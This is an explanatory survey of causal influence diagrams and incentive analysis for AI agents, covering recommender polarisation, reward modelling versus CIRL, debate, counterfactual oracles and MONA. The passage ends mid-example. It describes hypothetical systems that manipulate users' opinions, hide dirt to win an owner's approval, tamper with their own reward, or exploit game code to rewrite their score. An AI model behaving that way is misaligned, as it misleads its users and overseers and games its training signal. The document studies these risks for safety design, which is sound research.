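# Causal and game-theoretic models of AI agents: comparing designs and finding their risks

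## Decision problems drawn as causal graphs

Causal models of AI agents are diagrams, backed by probabilities, that represent an AI system as a decision-maker. Arrows run to the system from whatever it can observe, and from the system to whatever it can change, including the score that its training rewards. Researchers use the diagrams to compare designs before anyone builds them, and especially to find those under which a competent system would gain by manipulating its users, tampering with its own score or resisting correction. Game-theoretic versions place several decision-makers in one diagram. The approach combines decision analysis, which helps people choose under uncertainty, with the theory of cause and effect associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

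In 2023 Everitt, Hammond and colleagues wrote the first post of a series called *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* for the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members include researchers at DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They wanted to use such models to work out what kinds of agents people could create, along which dimensions those agents could differ, how to predict an agent's behaviour, and which relationships between agents do harm. The agents known so far are mostly animals, humans and human organisations, and the group expected the full range to be much larger. Most of the theory did not yet exist, but they hoped it would help designers avoid especially risky configurations and give regulators a better idea of what should count as sufficient evidence that a system is safe.

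The group defined an agent as a goal-directed system that acts as if it were trying to steer the world in some direction. They singled out agents as a source of danger because more influence over the world makes many goals easier to reach. An agent with the wrong goal might resist attempts to redirect it, unlike an asteroid on course for Earth.

Causality matters here because the properties people want from AI systems are causal. A good assistant influences the world in helpful ways and responds to instructions, both of which involve cause and effect. Manipulation is also causal, since saying that a recommender manipulated a user implies, among other things, that its choices changed what the user thinks.

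### A recommender in three variables

That accusation makes a convenient small example. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that recommends a series of posts to a user. Its designers want it to choose posts that suit the user's interests, since those earn clicks. They do not want it to use polarising posts to make the user's clicks more predictable. The smallest version of the problem has three variables: the posts D, which are either political or apolitical; the user's opinion O after seeing them; and the clicks U. Posts affect opinion, and both affect clicks, so the arrows are D → O, D → U and O → U.

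This is a causal graph, a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. An outside change to one variable can affect only the variables downstream of it. The graph shows only the structure, not how strongly posts sway opinion or which way they sway it.

A structural causal model fills that in. Each variable gets a function that computes it from its direct causes and from one random input of its own, which stands for everything the modeller left out:

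- D = f(ε₁)
- O = g(D, ε₂)
- U = h(D, O, ε₃)

The random inputs (exogenous variables) are independent of one another and are the only source of chance in the model. Their values determine every other variable, which can be computed by working down the list. The probability of any outcome, say political posts followed by a click, is the total probability of all the combinations of input values that lead to it.

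An intervention replaces one of these functions from outside. If a researcher could set the user's opinion directly, written do(O = o), the constant o would replace the function g. Clicks might change, because h takes opinion as an argument, but posts would not. Observing an opinion, by contrast, gives evidence about which posts the user saw, because a user with hardened views is more likely to have seen political ones. A soft intervention substitutes a new function instead of a constant, as a media literacy lesson would if it weakened the effect of posts on opinion.

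Counterfactuals take more work because they concern what would have happened to a particular user. Suppose that political posts harden the opinions of susceptible users only, that users click on political posts only if their opinion has hardened, and that they click on apolitical posts only when bored. Susceptibility is the random input to opinion, and boredom is the random input to clicks. One user saw political posts, and their opinion hardened and they clicked. The counterfactual question is whether the same user would have clicked if shown apolitical posts instead.

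The calculation starts by updating the random inputs on what happened. This user must be susceptible, but the click gives no evidence about boredom, because boredom doesn't affect clicks on political posts. Next, the constant "apolitical" replaces f. Finally, the model is run again with the updated inputs: the opinion stays soft, and the user clicks if bored. The probability that the answer is yes is therefore the probability that users in general are bored.

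Everitt and colleagues also use nested counterfactuals, which feed the result of one hypothetical into another. One example keeps the political posts but gives the user the opinion that apolitical posts would have produced. In the toy model, the user then doesn't click, so the political posts caused the click entirely by changing the user's opinion. The designers need to separate this effect from the posts' direct effect on clicks because only the effect through opinion worries them.

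Pearl proposed a ladder of prediction, intervention and counterfactuals, and Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* what a model needs for each. Prediction from observations needs only the joint probabilities of the variables. Predicting the effects of interventions needs arrows that are truly causal. Counterfactuals need the deterministic functions that relate the variables, which Hammond, Everitt and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Causality: A Brief Introduction* are often hard to establish in practice.

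A reader objected under that post that somebody has to decide how to divide the world into variables before any causal claim makes sense, and that an AI system might divide it differently from a human. Someone defending the approach replied that every variable needs a well-defined way to measure it and a well-defined way to set it, and that anyone who runs the experiment will then find the same distribution of results. Both sides ended up agreeing that causality is relative to the chosen variables. In the recommender, posts and clicks are easy to measure and set, but opinion can only be measured roughly, by survey, and nobody has a way to set it. The model therefore handles opinion least well, although it is the variable that worries the designers most.

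### Reading independence off the graph

D-separation is a test of whether learning the value of one variable could give an observer any information about another, given what the observer already knows. It needs only the graph, not the functions. The test examines every path between the two variables, where a path can follow arrows in either direction, and looks at each variable along the path together with its two neighbours. The arrows connecting these three variables can form only three patterns, and Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* gives an everyday example of each.

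In a **chain**, yesterday's stock price affects today's, which affects tomorrow's. Yesterday's price helps predict tomorrow's unless the observer already knows today's, because observing the middle variable of a chain blocks the path.

In a **fork**, one cause has two effects. For example, a coin spun on a table instead of tossed may favor one side. This bias affects every spin, so the result of the first spin is a clue to the bias and hence to the second spin. If the observer already knows the bias, the first result is no longer a clue to the second, so here too, observing the middle variable blocks the path.

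A **collider** is a common effect of two causes. Unlike the middle variable of a chain or fork, it blocks a path when it is unobserved, and observing it or anything downstream of it opens the path. For example, a cold or an allergy to the host's cat can make a visitor sneeze. If we don't know whether the visitor is sneezing, learning that they have a cold doesn't change the probability that they have the allergy. Once we see them sneeze, evidence for one cause makes the other less likely. Scratches on the furniture suggest that the host has a cat, which makes the allergy more likely and the cold less likely.

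A single blocked pattern blocks the whole path, and a set of observations d-separates two variables when it blocks every path between them. In the recommender, no observation can d-separate posts from clicks, because a direct arrow joins them. If that arrow were removed, so that posts affected clicks only through the user's opinion, observing that opinion would d-separate them.

If two variables are d-separated, they are independent under every set of probabilities that fits the graph. If they are not d-separated, Hammond and colleagues note, they are dependent under at least one such set. Shachter gives the example of a contest in which two coins decide a prize. Arrows run from both coins to the prize, but if the coins are fair and the player wins when they match, seeing either coin alone gives no information about the result. A graph can therefore show that two variables must be independent,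 but otherwise only that they could be dependent. The incentive tests that researchers later built on d-separation have the same limit.

Chains and forks also imply the same independences, so independence cannot always show which way the arrows point. In Shachter's example, a vehicle's fuel level determines both the gauge reading and whether a mission succeeds. A graph in which the gauge reading determines the fuel level, which in turn determines the mission's success, has the same independences but different causal implications. Pushing the needle to "full" changes nothing else in the first graph, but fills the tank in the second.

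### Influence diagrams

The field's other origin is the influence diagram. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2006), analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973, when they were modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to value the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected. The standard tool was a decision tree, which has a branch for every outcome of every event, so ten events with two outcomes each produce 1,024 paths. The region had far too many possible scenarios to draw this way. An influence diagram has only one node for each event.

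Ronald Howard and James Matheson, the decision analysts most closely associated with influence diagrams, date the invention to the mid-1970s in their *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005). Their original manuscript became a technical report in 1981, but it was hard to obtain. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, explains that no journal had ever published it, so he printed it in *Decision Analysis* more than twenty years later. The manuscript, published as Howard and Matheson (2005), *Influence Diagrams*, begins by saying that mathematical descriptions are a poor way to communicate with most people. Horvitz likewise thought the diagrams' greatest strength was that they engage the decision maker, who is often not an expert in the method.

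Shachter's example of choosing a holiday has all the parts:

- A **decision node**, the holiday activity, is a variable under the decision-maker's control.
- **Chance nodes**, the weather and the weather forecast, are variables that the decision-maker does not control. An arrow runs from the weather to the forecast.
- A **utility node**, satisfaction, is a number that the decision-maker wants to be high. Arrows run into it from the weather and from the activity.
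- An **information link** is an arrow into a decision. The one from the forecast to the activity means that the traveller will have seen the forecast before booking.

The diagram has no arrow from the weather to the activity, because the traveller has to book before knowing the weather. Information links show only what the traveller knows at the time of the decision. Shachter warns against reading them as a list of what the decision depends on, since a good choice of holiday depends on everything in the diagram, including how reliable forecasts are and how much the traveller hates rain.

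A policy is a rule that turns those observations into a choice, such as "book the beach if the forecast is good and the city otherwise". A policy can be random, so in general it assigns a probability π(d | pa) to each option d, given the observed values pa of the decision's parents. Fixing the policy gives every variable a probability distribution. The policy's value is its expected utility, V(π) = E[ΣU | π], where the sum is over the utility nodes, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. Decision analysts also used the diagrams to calculate the value of information. The forecast's value to the traveller is the optimal policy's value with the forecast link minus the optimal policy's value without it.

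Influence diagrams had little effect on computer science for some time. In *Influence Diagrams: Historical and Personal Perspectives*, Pearl (2005) attributed this to missing formal foundations, including an explicit treatment of independence and efficient methods of calculation. Bayesian networks, which are graphs of chance variables alone, had these from the start and became the focus of research. The arrows in an influence diagram also didn't all have to be causal, so a diagram could contain something like the backwards fuel gauge. Researchers who wanted to ask about interventions had to require that every arrow represent cause and effect, and a diagram that meets this requirement is a causal influence diagram. Others extended influence diagrams to several decision-makers.

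Relabeling the nodes turns the recommender model into a causal influence diagram. Posts become the decision, opinion stays a chance node and clicks become the utility. The structural model no longer includes the function f that computed the posts. Any policy that takes the place of f restores an ordinary structural causal model, to which interventions and counterfactuals apply. The diagram has no node for the designers' dislike of manipulation, because the algorithm's score does not reflect it.

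### From advice to prediction

Decision analysts drew and solved diagrams to advise a person facing a choice. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used the same method to find out what a machine learning system would have an incentive to observe and influence. The 2021 paper describes this as inverting the perspective, since the diagram is now used to predict the behaviour of a system trained to optimise some objective.

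In one of Shachter's medical examples, a patient considering a screening test draws her later treatment as a decision, because she will choose it. A health-care provider considering whether to offer the test draws the same treatment as a chance node, because someone else will choose it and the provider can only estimate how. The AI researchers are in the provider's position, yet they keep the decision node. Instead of estimating probabilities, they assume that the system follows an optimal policy for the utility in the diagram. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues connected this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between the physical stance, which treats a thing as a mechanism, and the intentional stance, which treats it as having aims.

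Assuming that a system will follow the optimal policy makes it possible to predict its behaviour before anyone has built it. This assumption is also the method's weakest point, because a trained system may depart from the optimal policy if training stopped short of the optimum or instilled some other goal. The diagram would then be wrong about the system, whereas a diagram used to advise a traveller is still good advice even if the traveller ignores it.

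Designs are easy to compare in this setting because facts about the world are kept separate from facts about the agent. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, point out that a causal model, once learned, does not depend on the agent or its preferences. A designer can keep the arrows that describe how users form opinions, replace clicks with some other score, and solve the diagram again. The 2021 analysis allows only one decision, but that decision can be a classifier's prediction or the choice of a complete policy for a task with many steps.

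Putting a decision-maker in the model makes interventions ambiguous. Suppose a platform gives all its users the lesson in media literacy. If the recommender has finished training, it keeps its old policy, and the lesson changes only how users react. If the lesson comes first, training will find a policy that suits users who have had the lesson, and the posts they see may change too. Hammond and colleagues call these post-policy and pre-policy interventions. To distinguish the two in a single graph, they add nodes for the mechanisms that determine the variables, so that a policy can respond to a change in those mechanisms as well as to what the agent observes.

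## Proposed AI designs drawn in one notation (2019)

By 2019 researchers had published many proposals for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. The proposals were hard to compare because each had its own concepts and assumptions. For instance, in both reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent learns what a person wants, and it wasn't obvious how the two differed.

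Everitt, Kumar and colleagues redrew the most prominent proposed AI designs in one notation in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019). They called each design a framework, meaning a way of building or training a system, or of placing it in an environment, so that it learns or achieves some goal. They left out the details of algorithms and tasks because these can obscure patterns common to all capable systems in the same framework. Some of the paper's thirteen diagrams show standard machine learning, and the others show proposals to make it safer.

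### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The basic model is a Markov decision process, which runs in steps. At step i the environment is in a state Sᵢ, the agent takes an action Aᵢ, and the state yields a reward Rᵢ:

- S₁ comes from a starting distribution
- Sᵢ₊₁ comes from T(Sᵢ, Aᵢ)
- Rᵢ comes from R(Sᵢ)

In the diagram, arrows run from each state to its reward and to the next state, and from each action to the next state. An information link runs from the current state to the current action. There is one agent, and its utility is the sum of the rewards. If it knows the functions T and R, it needs no other information links, because in a Markov process the current state contains everything from the past that could help predict the future.

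For an agent that doesn't know T and R, Everitt and colleagues add a node for what is unknown about each function. They also link earlier states, actions and rewards to each decision, since these are the agent's only evidence about the unknowns. If the agent can't see the state either, they replace the links from states with links from observations. The recommender from the previous section is such an agent, because the user's opinion is part of its state but its only evidence is its own record of posts and clicks.

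### Two ways to learn what a person wants

A good reward function is hard to write down outside games. In reward modelling, people instead give feedback, such as scores or demonstrations, and a program learns from it to predict how much reward a state deserves. The diagram for this design adds two kinds of node to the basic diagram, one for the feedback Dᵢ and one for the person's preferences Θᴴ, which the agent never observes.

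- Dᵢ = G(S₁, A₁, …, Sᵢ, Aᵢ; Θᴴ)
- Rᵢ = M(Sᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁)

Here G is whatever process produces the feedback, and M is the learned reward model. The agent is still the only decision-maker. The person supplies data, and M computes the agent's utility from it.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the person becomes a decision-maker too. The person and the agent both influence the next state, and they share one utility. The person knows Θᴴ, which here determines the rewards directly, but the agent has to infer it from the person's actions. The agent doesn't observe its rewards, so it may finish the task unsure how well it did.

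The two diagrams look alike if the person's actions in CIRL are treated as the feedback in reward modelling. But in reward modelling, preferences affect rewards only through the feedback (Θᴴ → D → R), while in CIRL an arrow runs directly from Θᴴ to R. Everitt and colleagues identify this as a key difference between the designs.

Suppose a cleaning robot sweeps dirt under a rug, and its owner sees a clean floor and gives it full marks. Under reward modelling, those marks help determine later rewards, so the robot may learn that hiding dirt raises its reward. The diagram contains a path from the robot's actions through the marks to its later rewards, which means the robot could gain by influencing the marks. In CIRL, the owner's actual preference for a clean house determines the reward, so hidden dirt lowers it even if the owner looks pleased.

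CIRL looks safer here partly because its diagram leaves out the hard step of working out preferences from actions. When a reader raised the comparison of diagrams in a forum discussion, the authors described CIRL as a high-level framework in which the agent "somehow" makes this inference. A real robot needs a particular rule for it. If that rule leads the robot to infer wrongly from the owner's smile that the owner prefers hidden dirt, the robot will act on the mistake, and the direct arrow from preferences to reward will no longer describe what it pursues.

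### Systems that answer questions

The remaining diagrams start from systems that answer questions. In ordinary supervised learning, the question might be an image and the answer a description of it. The reward depends on the system's answer and the correct label. The diagram has no arrow from the answer to the label, because the system's answers don't affect the labels in the training data.

This works only if somebody can check the answer. If a system recommends a policy for keeping the climate healthy a century from now, its trainers can't follow the advice for 100 years before deciding on a reward. In debate, two systems each propose an answer and then argue for their own proposal and against their opponent's. The user decides which system was more convincing, and only the winner gets the reward.

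The debate diagram has two decision-makers, each of which makes a series of statements and has its own utility. Both utilities depend on a single chance node, the user's judgement. CIRL also has two decision-makers, but they have the same goal, whereas each debater wins at the other's expense.

The debate diagram does not include the correct answer, so training can proceed without waiting a century. However, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the winning answer is right. A debater gains only by persuading the user, so debate is useful only to the extent that good arguments are more persuasive than bad ones. That depends on the function inside the judgement node, which the arrows do not show.

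Iterated distillation and amplification approaches the same problem by breaking a hard question into simpler ones. An existing system answers the simpler questions, the user combines the results into an approximate answer, and a more powerful system learns to give that answer directly. The new system can then help with still harder questions. Unlike a debater, it doesn't have to persuade anyone, because its reward depends on agreement with the approximate answer. But it can inherit errors from the earlier system or the user.

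### How designs can differ

The diagrams in the 2019 paper differ in five main ways, though the paper doesn't list them itself. The most visible difference is what each party observes before it decides. Unlike the ordinary agent, the CIRL agent never sees its rewards.

Designs also differ in how much of the world their actions can affect. A system that predicts share prices looks like an ordinary supervised learner until traders act on its predictions before the price is recorded. If it then predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, and enough people trust it, the company may go bankrupt and the system will receive full reward for an accurate prediction. In the diagram, the only change from ordinary supervised learning is an added arrow from the answer to the state of the world.

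Moving the utility can remove this incentive without limiting what the answer affects. A counterfactual oracle is rewarded for predicting what would have happened if nobody had read its answer. Its diagram contains two versions of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't, and only the second affects the reward. The oracle's answer can still bankrupt the company, but the bankruptcy doesn't increase the oracle's reward. A forum reader objected that this assumes too much, including that the automated scoring can't be manipulated and that it measures the right quantity. The authors agreed that their argument holds only under those assumptions.

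A design can have many more than two decision-makers. In Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services, one service might model the world, another plan and another make decisions. Each has limited resources and a short-term goal, although together they may be very competent. In the diagram, each service has its own decision and utility, and its output goes to the next service. Everitt and colleagues concede that the collection doesn't fit naturally into a notation built around individual agents. The number of agents is also partly the modeller's choice. When earlier AI systems help to produce the feedback for reward modelling, Everitt and colleagues include those systems in G because drawing them separately added complication and little insight.

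The fifth difference is what stays fixed between training and use. Many systems stop learning when their developers deploy them, and then receive no more reward. Everitt and colleagues call the utility of such a system "a kind of fiction", but expect it to keep acting as if it were optimising the reward from training. On this view, a share-price predictor trained on old prices has no incentive to bankrupt companies, even if traders later act on its predictions, because its answers never affected the labels during training. One reader replied that the objective inferred from a trained agent's behaviour often differs from its training objective. Everitt and colleagues called this a fair point and said they should probably weaken the claim. The basic diagram has one set of arrows and one utility, so the person drawing it has to decide whether it describes the system in training or in use.

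Nobody appears to have listed all the possible designs. The 2019 paper compares designs already proposed, and in 2023 Everitt and colleagues still treated the range of possible agents as an open question. A complete list is possible only after someone fixes the variables and the choices to consider. For example, three yes-or-no choices give eight designs, but another researcher could split one variable into two and get more.

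### Classifications by properties

Other researchers classify agents by what they can do, without modelling the causes and effects around them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, took seven definitions of AI agents from computer science and drew out four properties, each with levels from 0 to 5:

- **Autonomy** is the ability to act without outside direction. They adapted this scale from the one for self-driving vehicles.
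- **Efficacy** combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters. Environments can be simulated, "mediated" (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical.
- **Goal complexity** runs from a single goal that the agent pursues directly to goals that it generates for itself.
- **Generality** runs from a single task to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

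They then scored four systems: the Go program AlphaGo, two language models and Waymo's self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Assigning the scores takes some judgement. An agent with comprehensive control of a simulated environment should get an efficacy of 3, the same as one with slight influence on the physical world. AlphaGo gets a 1, despite its mastery of Go, because it can't change the rules and affects only the outcome of games. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the efficacy levels as heuristics. They also stress that a profile can change when developers give the same model new tools or memory, or put it into a service with hundreds of millions of users.

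Profiles like these help determine how much oversight a system needs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for an agent at autonomy level 1, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. A regulator can often estimate the levels without knowing the reward used in training. Such lists are common, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) compiles attributes of agentic AI from 21 scholarly works.

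However, a profile does not show what an agent would gain by using its abilities. The share-price predictor and the counterfactual oracle could have identical profiles, since they answer the same questions for the same traders, yet only the predictor can earn reward by bankrupting a company. A causal diagram can show whether a system has a reason to do harm, but a designer who wants to know how much harm it could do needs something closer to a profile. For example, a Go program and a driving system trained by reinforcement learning could share the basic diagram of states, actions and rewards, although a bad action loses a game in one case and may kill someone in the other.

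A 2026 workshop paper extends classification by properties to the agent's surroundings. Donnat, in *Governing AI Economic Agency*, objects to measuring autonomy on a single scale and divides it into eight functions: perception, modelling, planning, decision-making, execution, orchestration of other agents, memory and learning. The paper adds six "gates" through which an agent might enter the human economy. They cover legal standing, finance, digital infrastructure, physical infrastructure, scarce resources such as computing power, and the labour market. If a is the agent's configuration and m is the state of the gates, then

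A_actual ⊆ A_practicable(a, m) ∩ A_authorised(a, m) ⊆ A_theoretical(a)

In words, the agent does only what is both feasible and permitted, and all of that lies within what its capabilities would allow. Donnat argues that systemic risk depends on a and m together, giving the example of a trading agent. At first the agent devises strategies freely, but it can trade only shares, within limits set by the firm. Competition then leads the managers to lift the limits and allow derivatives. People still have to sign the contracts, so the risk stays contained. Later, regulators let automated entities make binding commitments, and clearing houses start accepting positions directly from agents. The agent can now carry out a derivatives strategy from start to finish, faster than people can supervise it, although neither the firm nor the regulators intended the combined result.

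The formula doesn't quite fit the argument. Donnat says agents can break rules, so enforcement is a design problem, but the formula places everything an agent actually does inside the authorised set. The levels of autonomy are also qualitative, and the framework covers only one agent at a time, a limit the paper lists among its open problems.

Even so, the list of gates shows which institution could close an open gate, which the 2019 diagrams do not. Opening a gate could add an arrow to a causal diagram, for instance from the agent's trades to binding contracts. The diagram would then show whether an agent that maximises profit has any use for the open gate.

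### Whether the diagrams only illustrate

In the forum discussion, a reader who liked some uses of the diagrams doubted that they showed much about AI systems, because each box stands for a complicated function whose details usually contain far more information about the system than the connections between boxes. The reader also thought that the paper divided CIRL and iterated distillation and amplification into boxes so differently that their diagrams weren't meaningfully comparable, and that the text might be enough if people need it to understand a diagram.

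The authors agreed that choosing how much to include in each node was a modelling decision, and said they had split and combined nodes several times in most of the diagrams. They attributed the mismatch to the proposals themselves, since CIRL leaves the method of inference open, while iterated distillation and amplification specifies in reasonable detail what the system should learn to predict. They didn't claim that everyone should always use these diagrams, but pointed out that causal graphs have a formal meaning, which information-flow diagrams seemed to lack. The reader accepted these points but still suggested that the authors were using the notation mainly to communicate.

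The 2019 paper proves no theorems and calculates no policies, and its diagrams were meant to be an accessible introduction to the field. The diagrams still have a formal meaning, so they can be corrected. A diagram is wrong if it has no directed path from a cause to its effect.

The notation also lets researchers derive results. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves criteria for finding certain incentives from a diagram's arrows alone. *MONA* (2025) applies one of these criteria to a training method that rewards each action for its immediate result and an overseer's approval, but leaves out later rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, because a path runs from its action through each of them to some part of its utility. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the next state and the current step's rewards.

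Such a result is only as reliable as the causal graph behind it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive, because it takes the graph as given and works out what the agent has an incentive to do. Another reader of the 2019 paper thought that safety problems would not follow from the graph, because modellers had too much freedom in drawing it. The 2019 paper itself draws ordinary reinforcement learning in two ways, first with one node for the whole state of the world, then with a separate node for the part of the world that computes the reward. Both can be accurate models of the same machine, but only the second shows that the agent could gain by tampering with its own reward function.

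## Reading an agent's incentives off the graph (2019 to 2021)

In 2019 Everitt and colleagues published two rules for working out an agent's incentives from the arrows in its diagram. One rule finds the variables the agent would benefit from observing, and the other finds those it would benefit from influencing. The second rule also picked out variables the agent could not influence, so in 2020 and 2021 an overlapping group of researchers introduced definitions that take the agent's abilities into account.

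### The first definitions and their fault

The running example in 2019 was a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat, with the person's fitness as its utility. The right number depends on the person's physical activity, which the system can't measure. It has only a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance based on the step count alone.

An agent has an observation incentive for a variable if seeing it before deciding would raise the agent's maximum expected utility. The calorie system has observation incentives for physical activity and the step count. It has none for the distance estimate, which is derived from the step count and adds no information to it.

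An agent has an intervention incentive on a variable if it could achieve higher expected utility by choosing how that variable behaves as well as making its own decision. The calorie system has one on physical activity, because exercise improves fitness. It also has one on the tracker's firmware, because better firmware would make the step count more accurate and so improve the advice.

But the system only recommends calories, and no arrow runs from that recommendation to the firmware. The 2019 definitions therefore overstated the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gave a starker example. Under those definitions, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it cannot bring that about. Similarly, a pilot has an observation incentive for the plane's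 altitude even when the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair.

Everitt and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that if we read the model literally, an agent can do nothing about a variable that isn't downstream of its decision, just as people can't do much about the strength of gravity. But they argued that models are only approximations. For example, the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code, so an agent could in principle use its moves to rewrite its own score. A designer would probably not think to draw an arrow from the moves to the scoring code, but an intervention incentive on that code would still be a sign that it is worth protecting.

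But such a broad warning makes safe designs look worse than they are. When nobody reads a counterfactual oracle's answer, it can't affect the world. Under the 2019 definitions, the oracle still had an incentive to influence the world and lacked only the ability to do so.

In 2021 Everitt and colleagues renamed the two original concepts "value of information" and "value of control", the terms decision analysts had used for them. They reserved the word "incentive" for two new concepts that depend on what the agent can observe and affect.

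### Value of information and value of control

Let V*(M) be the highest expected utility that any policy can reach in a model M. A variable X that isn't downstream of the decision D has value of information if

V*(M with the link X → D) > V*(M without that link)

A variable X, which can be any variable except the decision, has value of control if

max E[U | π, g] > max E[U | π]

On the left, the agent chooses both its policy π and a new function g that computes X from its usual inputs. On the right, it chooses only the policy. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) illustrates both ideas with a player who scores a point for guessing how a fair coin has landed. Seeing the coin first is worth 0.5 points, because the player is then always right instead of right half the time. Being able to place the coin is also worth 0.5 points.

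The recommender shows how the two values can differ. Suppose that a polarising post leaves the user polarised with probability 0.8 and a neutral post does so with probability 0.1. Users then click at these rates:

| | Polarised user | Moderate user |
|---|---|---|
| Polarising post | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Neutral post | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A polarising post gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 clicks on average, and a neutral one gets 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.57. The optimal policy is to show everyone the polarising post. If the recommender could also set opinions directly, it would polarise every user and get 0.90 clicks on average, so controlling opinions would add 0.10.

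Value of information doesn't apply to this opinion, because the user forms it only after the recommender has chosen a post. But the recommender would get more clicks if it had each user's susceptibility as an input. Suppose, consistent with the probabilities above, that 10% of users end up polarised whatever they see, 70% only if they see a polarising post, and 20% never. Given each user's group, the recommender would show neutral posts to the users who never become polarised, and their click rate would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. The average click rate would rise from 0.8 to 0.84, so the information is worth 0.04.

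These calculations need every number in the model, but the graphical criteria can be checked from the arrows alone. The test for whether X can have value of information starts with adding a link from X to the decision, if there isn't one already. If X is then d-separated from every utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and its other observations, it can't have value of information.

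In the calorie example, physical activity affects fitness directly, so nothing can d-separate the two. The distance estimate is connected to fitness only through the step count, which the system already observes, so that path is blocked. An observation that fails the test is called nonrequisite, and some optimal policy does not use it.

Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the **minimal reduction** of the graph. X can have value of control if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node. This path may pass through the decision, as does the path from firmware to step count to calories to fitness. The distance estimate has no such path, because the reduction deletes its only outgoing arrow.

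A variable can be useful to observe without being useful to control, and vice versa. For instance, dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise that the step count may have missed, so the calorie system would gain by observing them, but getting the clothes dirty in some other way would not make anyone fitter. By contrast, if the system already knows exactly what firmware the tracker runs, learning how skilled the tracker's designer was would add nothing, even though a more skilled designer might have made a better tracker.

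### Instrumental control incentives

An agent has a reason to control a variable X only if its decision affects X and X affects its utility. Carey and colleagues captured both conditions with a nested counterfactual. X(d) is the value that X would take if the decision were d, and U[X(d)] is the utility that would result if the agent kept its own decision but X took that value.

There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there are some observations pa that occur with positive probability and some alternative decision d for which

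E[U[X(d)] | pa, π*] ≠ E[U | pa, π*]

The 2020 paper called this a control incentive. Everitt and colleagues added "instrumental" in 2021 because controlling X is a means of gaining utility.

In the recommender, the optimal policy shows the polarising post. We can test for an incentive to control opinion by keeping that post but giving the user the opinion a neutral post would have produced. Only one user in ten is then polarised. Average clicks fall from 0.80 to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45, so the incentive is present.

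The recommender chooses the polarising post only because it changes users' opinions. Among users with the opinions that neutral posts produce, the polarising post gets 0.12 fewer clicks than a neutral post (0.45 against 0.57). Its effect on opinion then adds 0.35 clicks. If posts had no influence on opinion and users kept those opinions, the recommender would get more clicks from neutral posts.

A graph can have an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node, D → … → X → … → U. The recommender's diagram has such a path through opinion. The 2021 paper's version also has a node for the user's original opinion. That node has value of control, but no path leads to it from the posts, so there can't be an instrumental control incentive on it. The new definition also fixes the chess example. If nothing the program does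 can make its opponent resign immediately, there is no path from its move to that resignation, so there is no instrumental control incentive on it.

However, because the definition uses "≠", the incentive can be present even when the agent loses utility by changing X. Suppose that polarised users click on polarising posts at a rate of 0.7 and moderate users at a rate of 0.9, with everything else unchanged. The recommender still chooses the polarising post, which gets 0.74 clicks against 0.57 for the neutral post. The polarising post would get 0.88 if it left users with the opinions that a neutral post would have produced. Under the definition, the recommender has an incentive to control opinion, although it would get more clicks if its posts polarised fewer people.

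Instrumental control incentives also leave out side effects. If clicks didn't depend on opinion, there would be no incentive to control opinion, but the posts that earned the most clicks might still polarise people. To cover these cases, Carey defines an **impact incentive** relative to a baseline policy, such as showing only neutral posts. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy moves X more than a chosen distance from its value under the baseline. A graph admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and some utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if no path leads from X to the utility.

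Whether an effect counts as instrumental can depend on how someone draws the diagram. Carey's example is a Q-learner, which learns to estimate how much reward each action will lead to and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the modeller uses the eventual reward as the utility, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state, because the action affects the next state, which affects the reward. If the modeller uses the estimate instead, the incentive disappears and the next state becomes a side effect, because the estimate depends only on the current state and the action. Both diagrams describe the same machine, which could do the same harm in either case, and both admit an impact incentive on the next state.

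Carey and colleagues also warn that the absence of an incentive is little reassurance if another variable can act as a proxy. For example, a recommender whose score depends on users' anger but not on their opinions has no instrumental control incentive on opinion. But if the posts that make people angriest also polarise them, the recommender will polarise people anyway.

### Response incentives

The other new concept is about what influences the agent's decision. The main example in 2021 was a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions but doesn't want the model to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender.

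In this hypothetical university, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grades. Gender has no effect on any of these. The model sees each applicant's high school and gender, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction.

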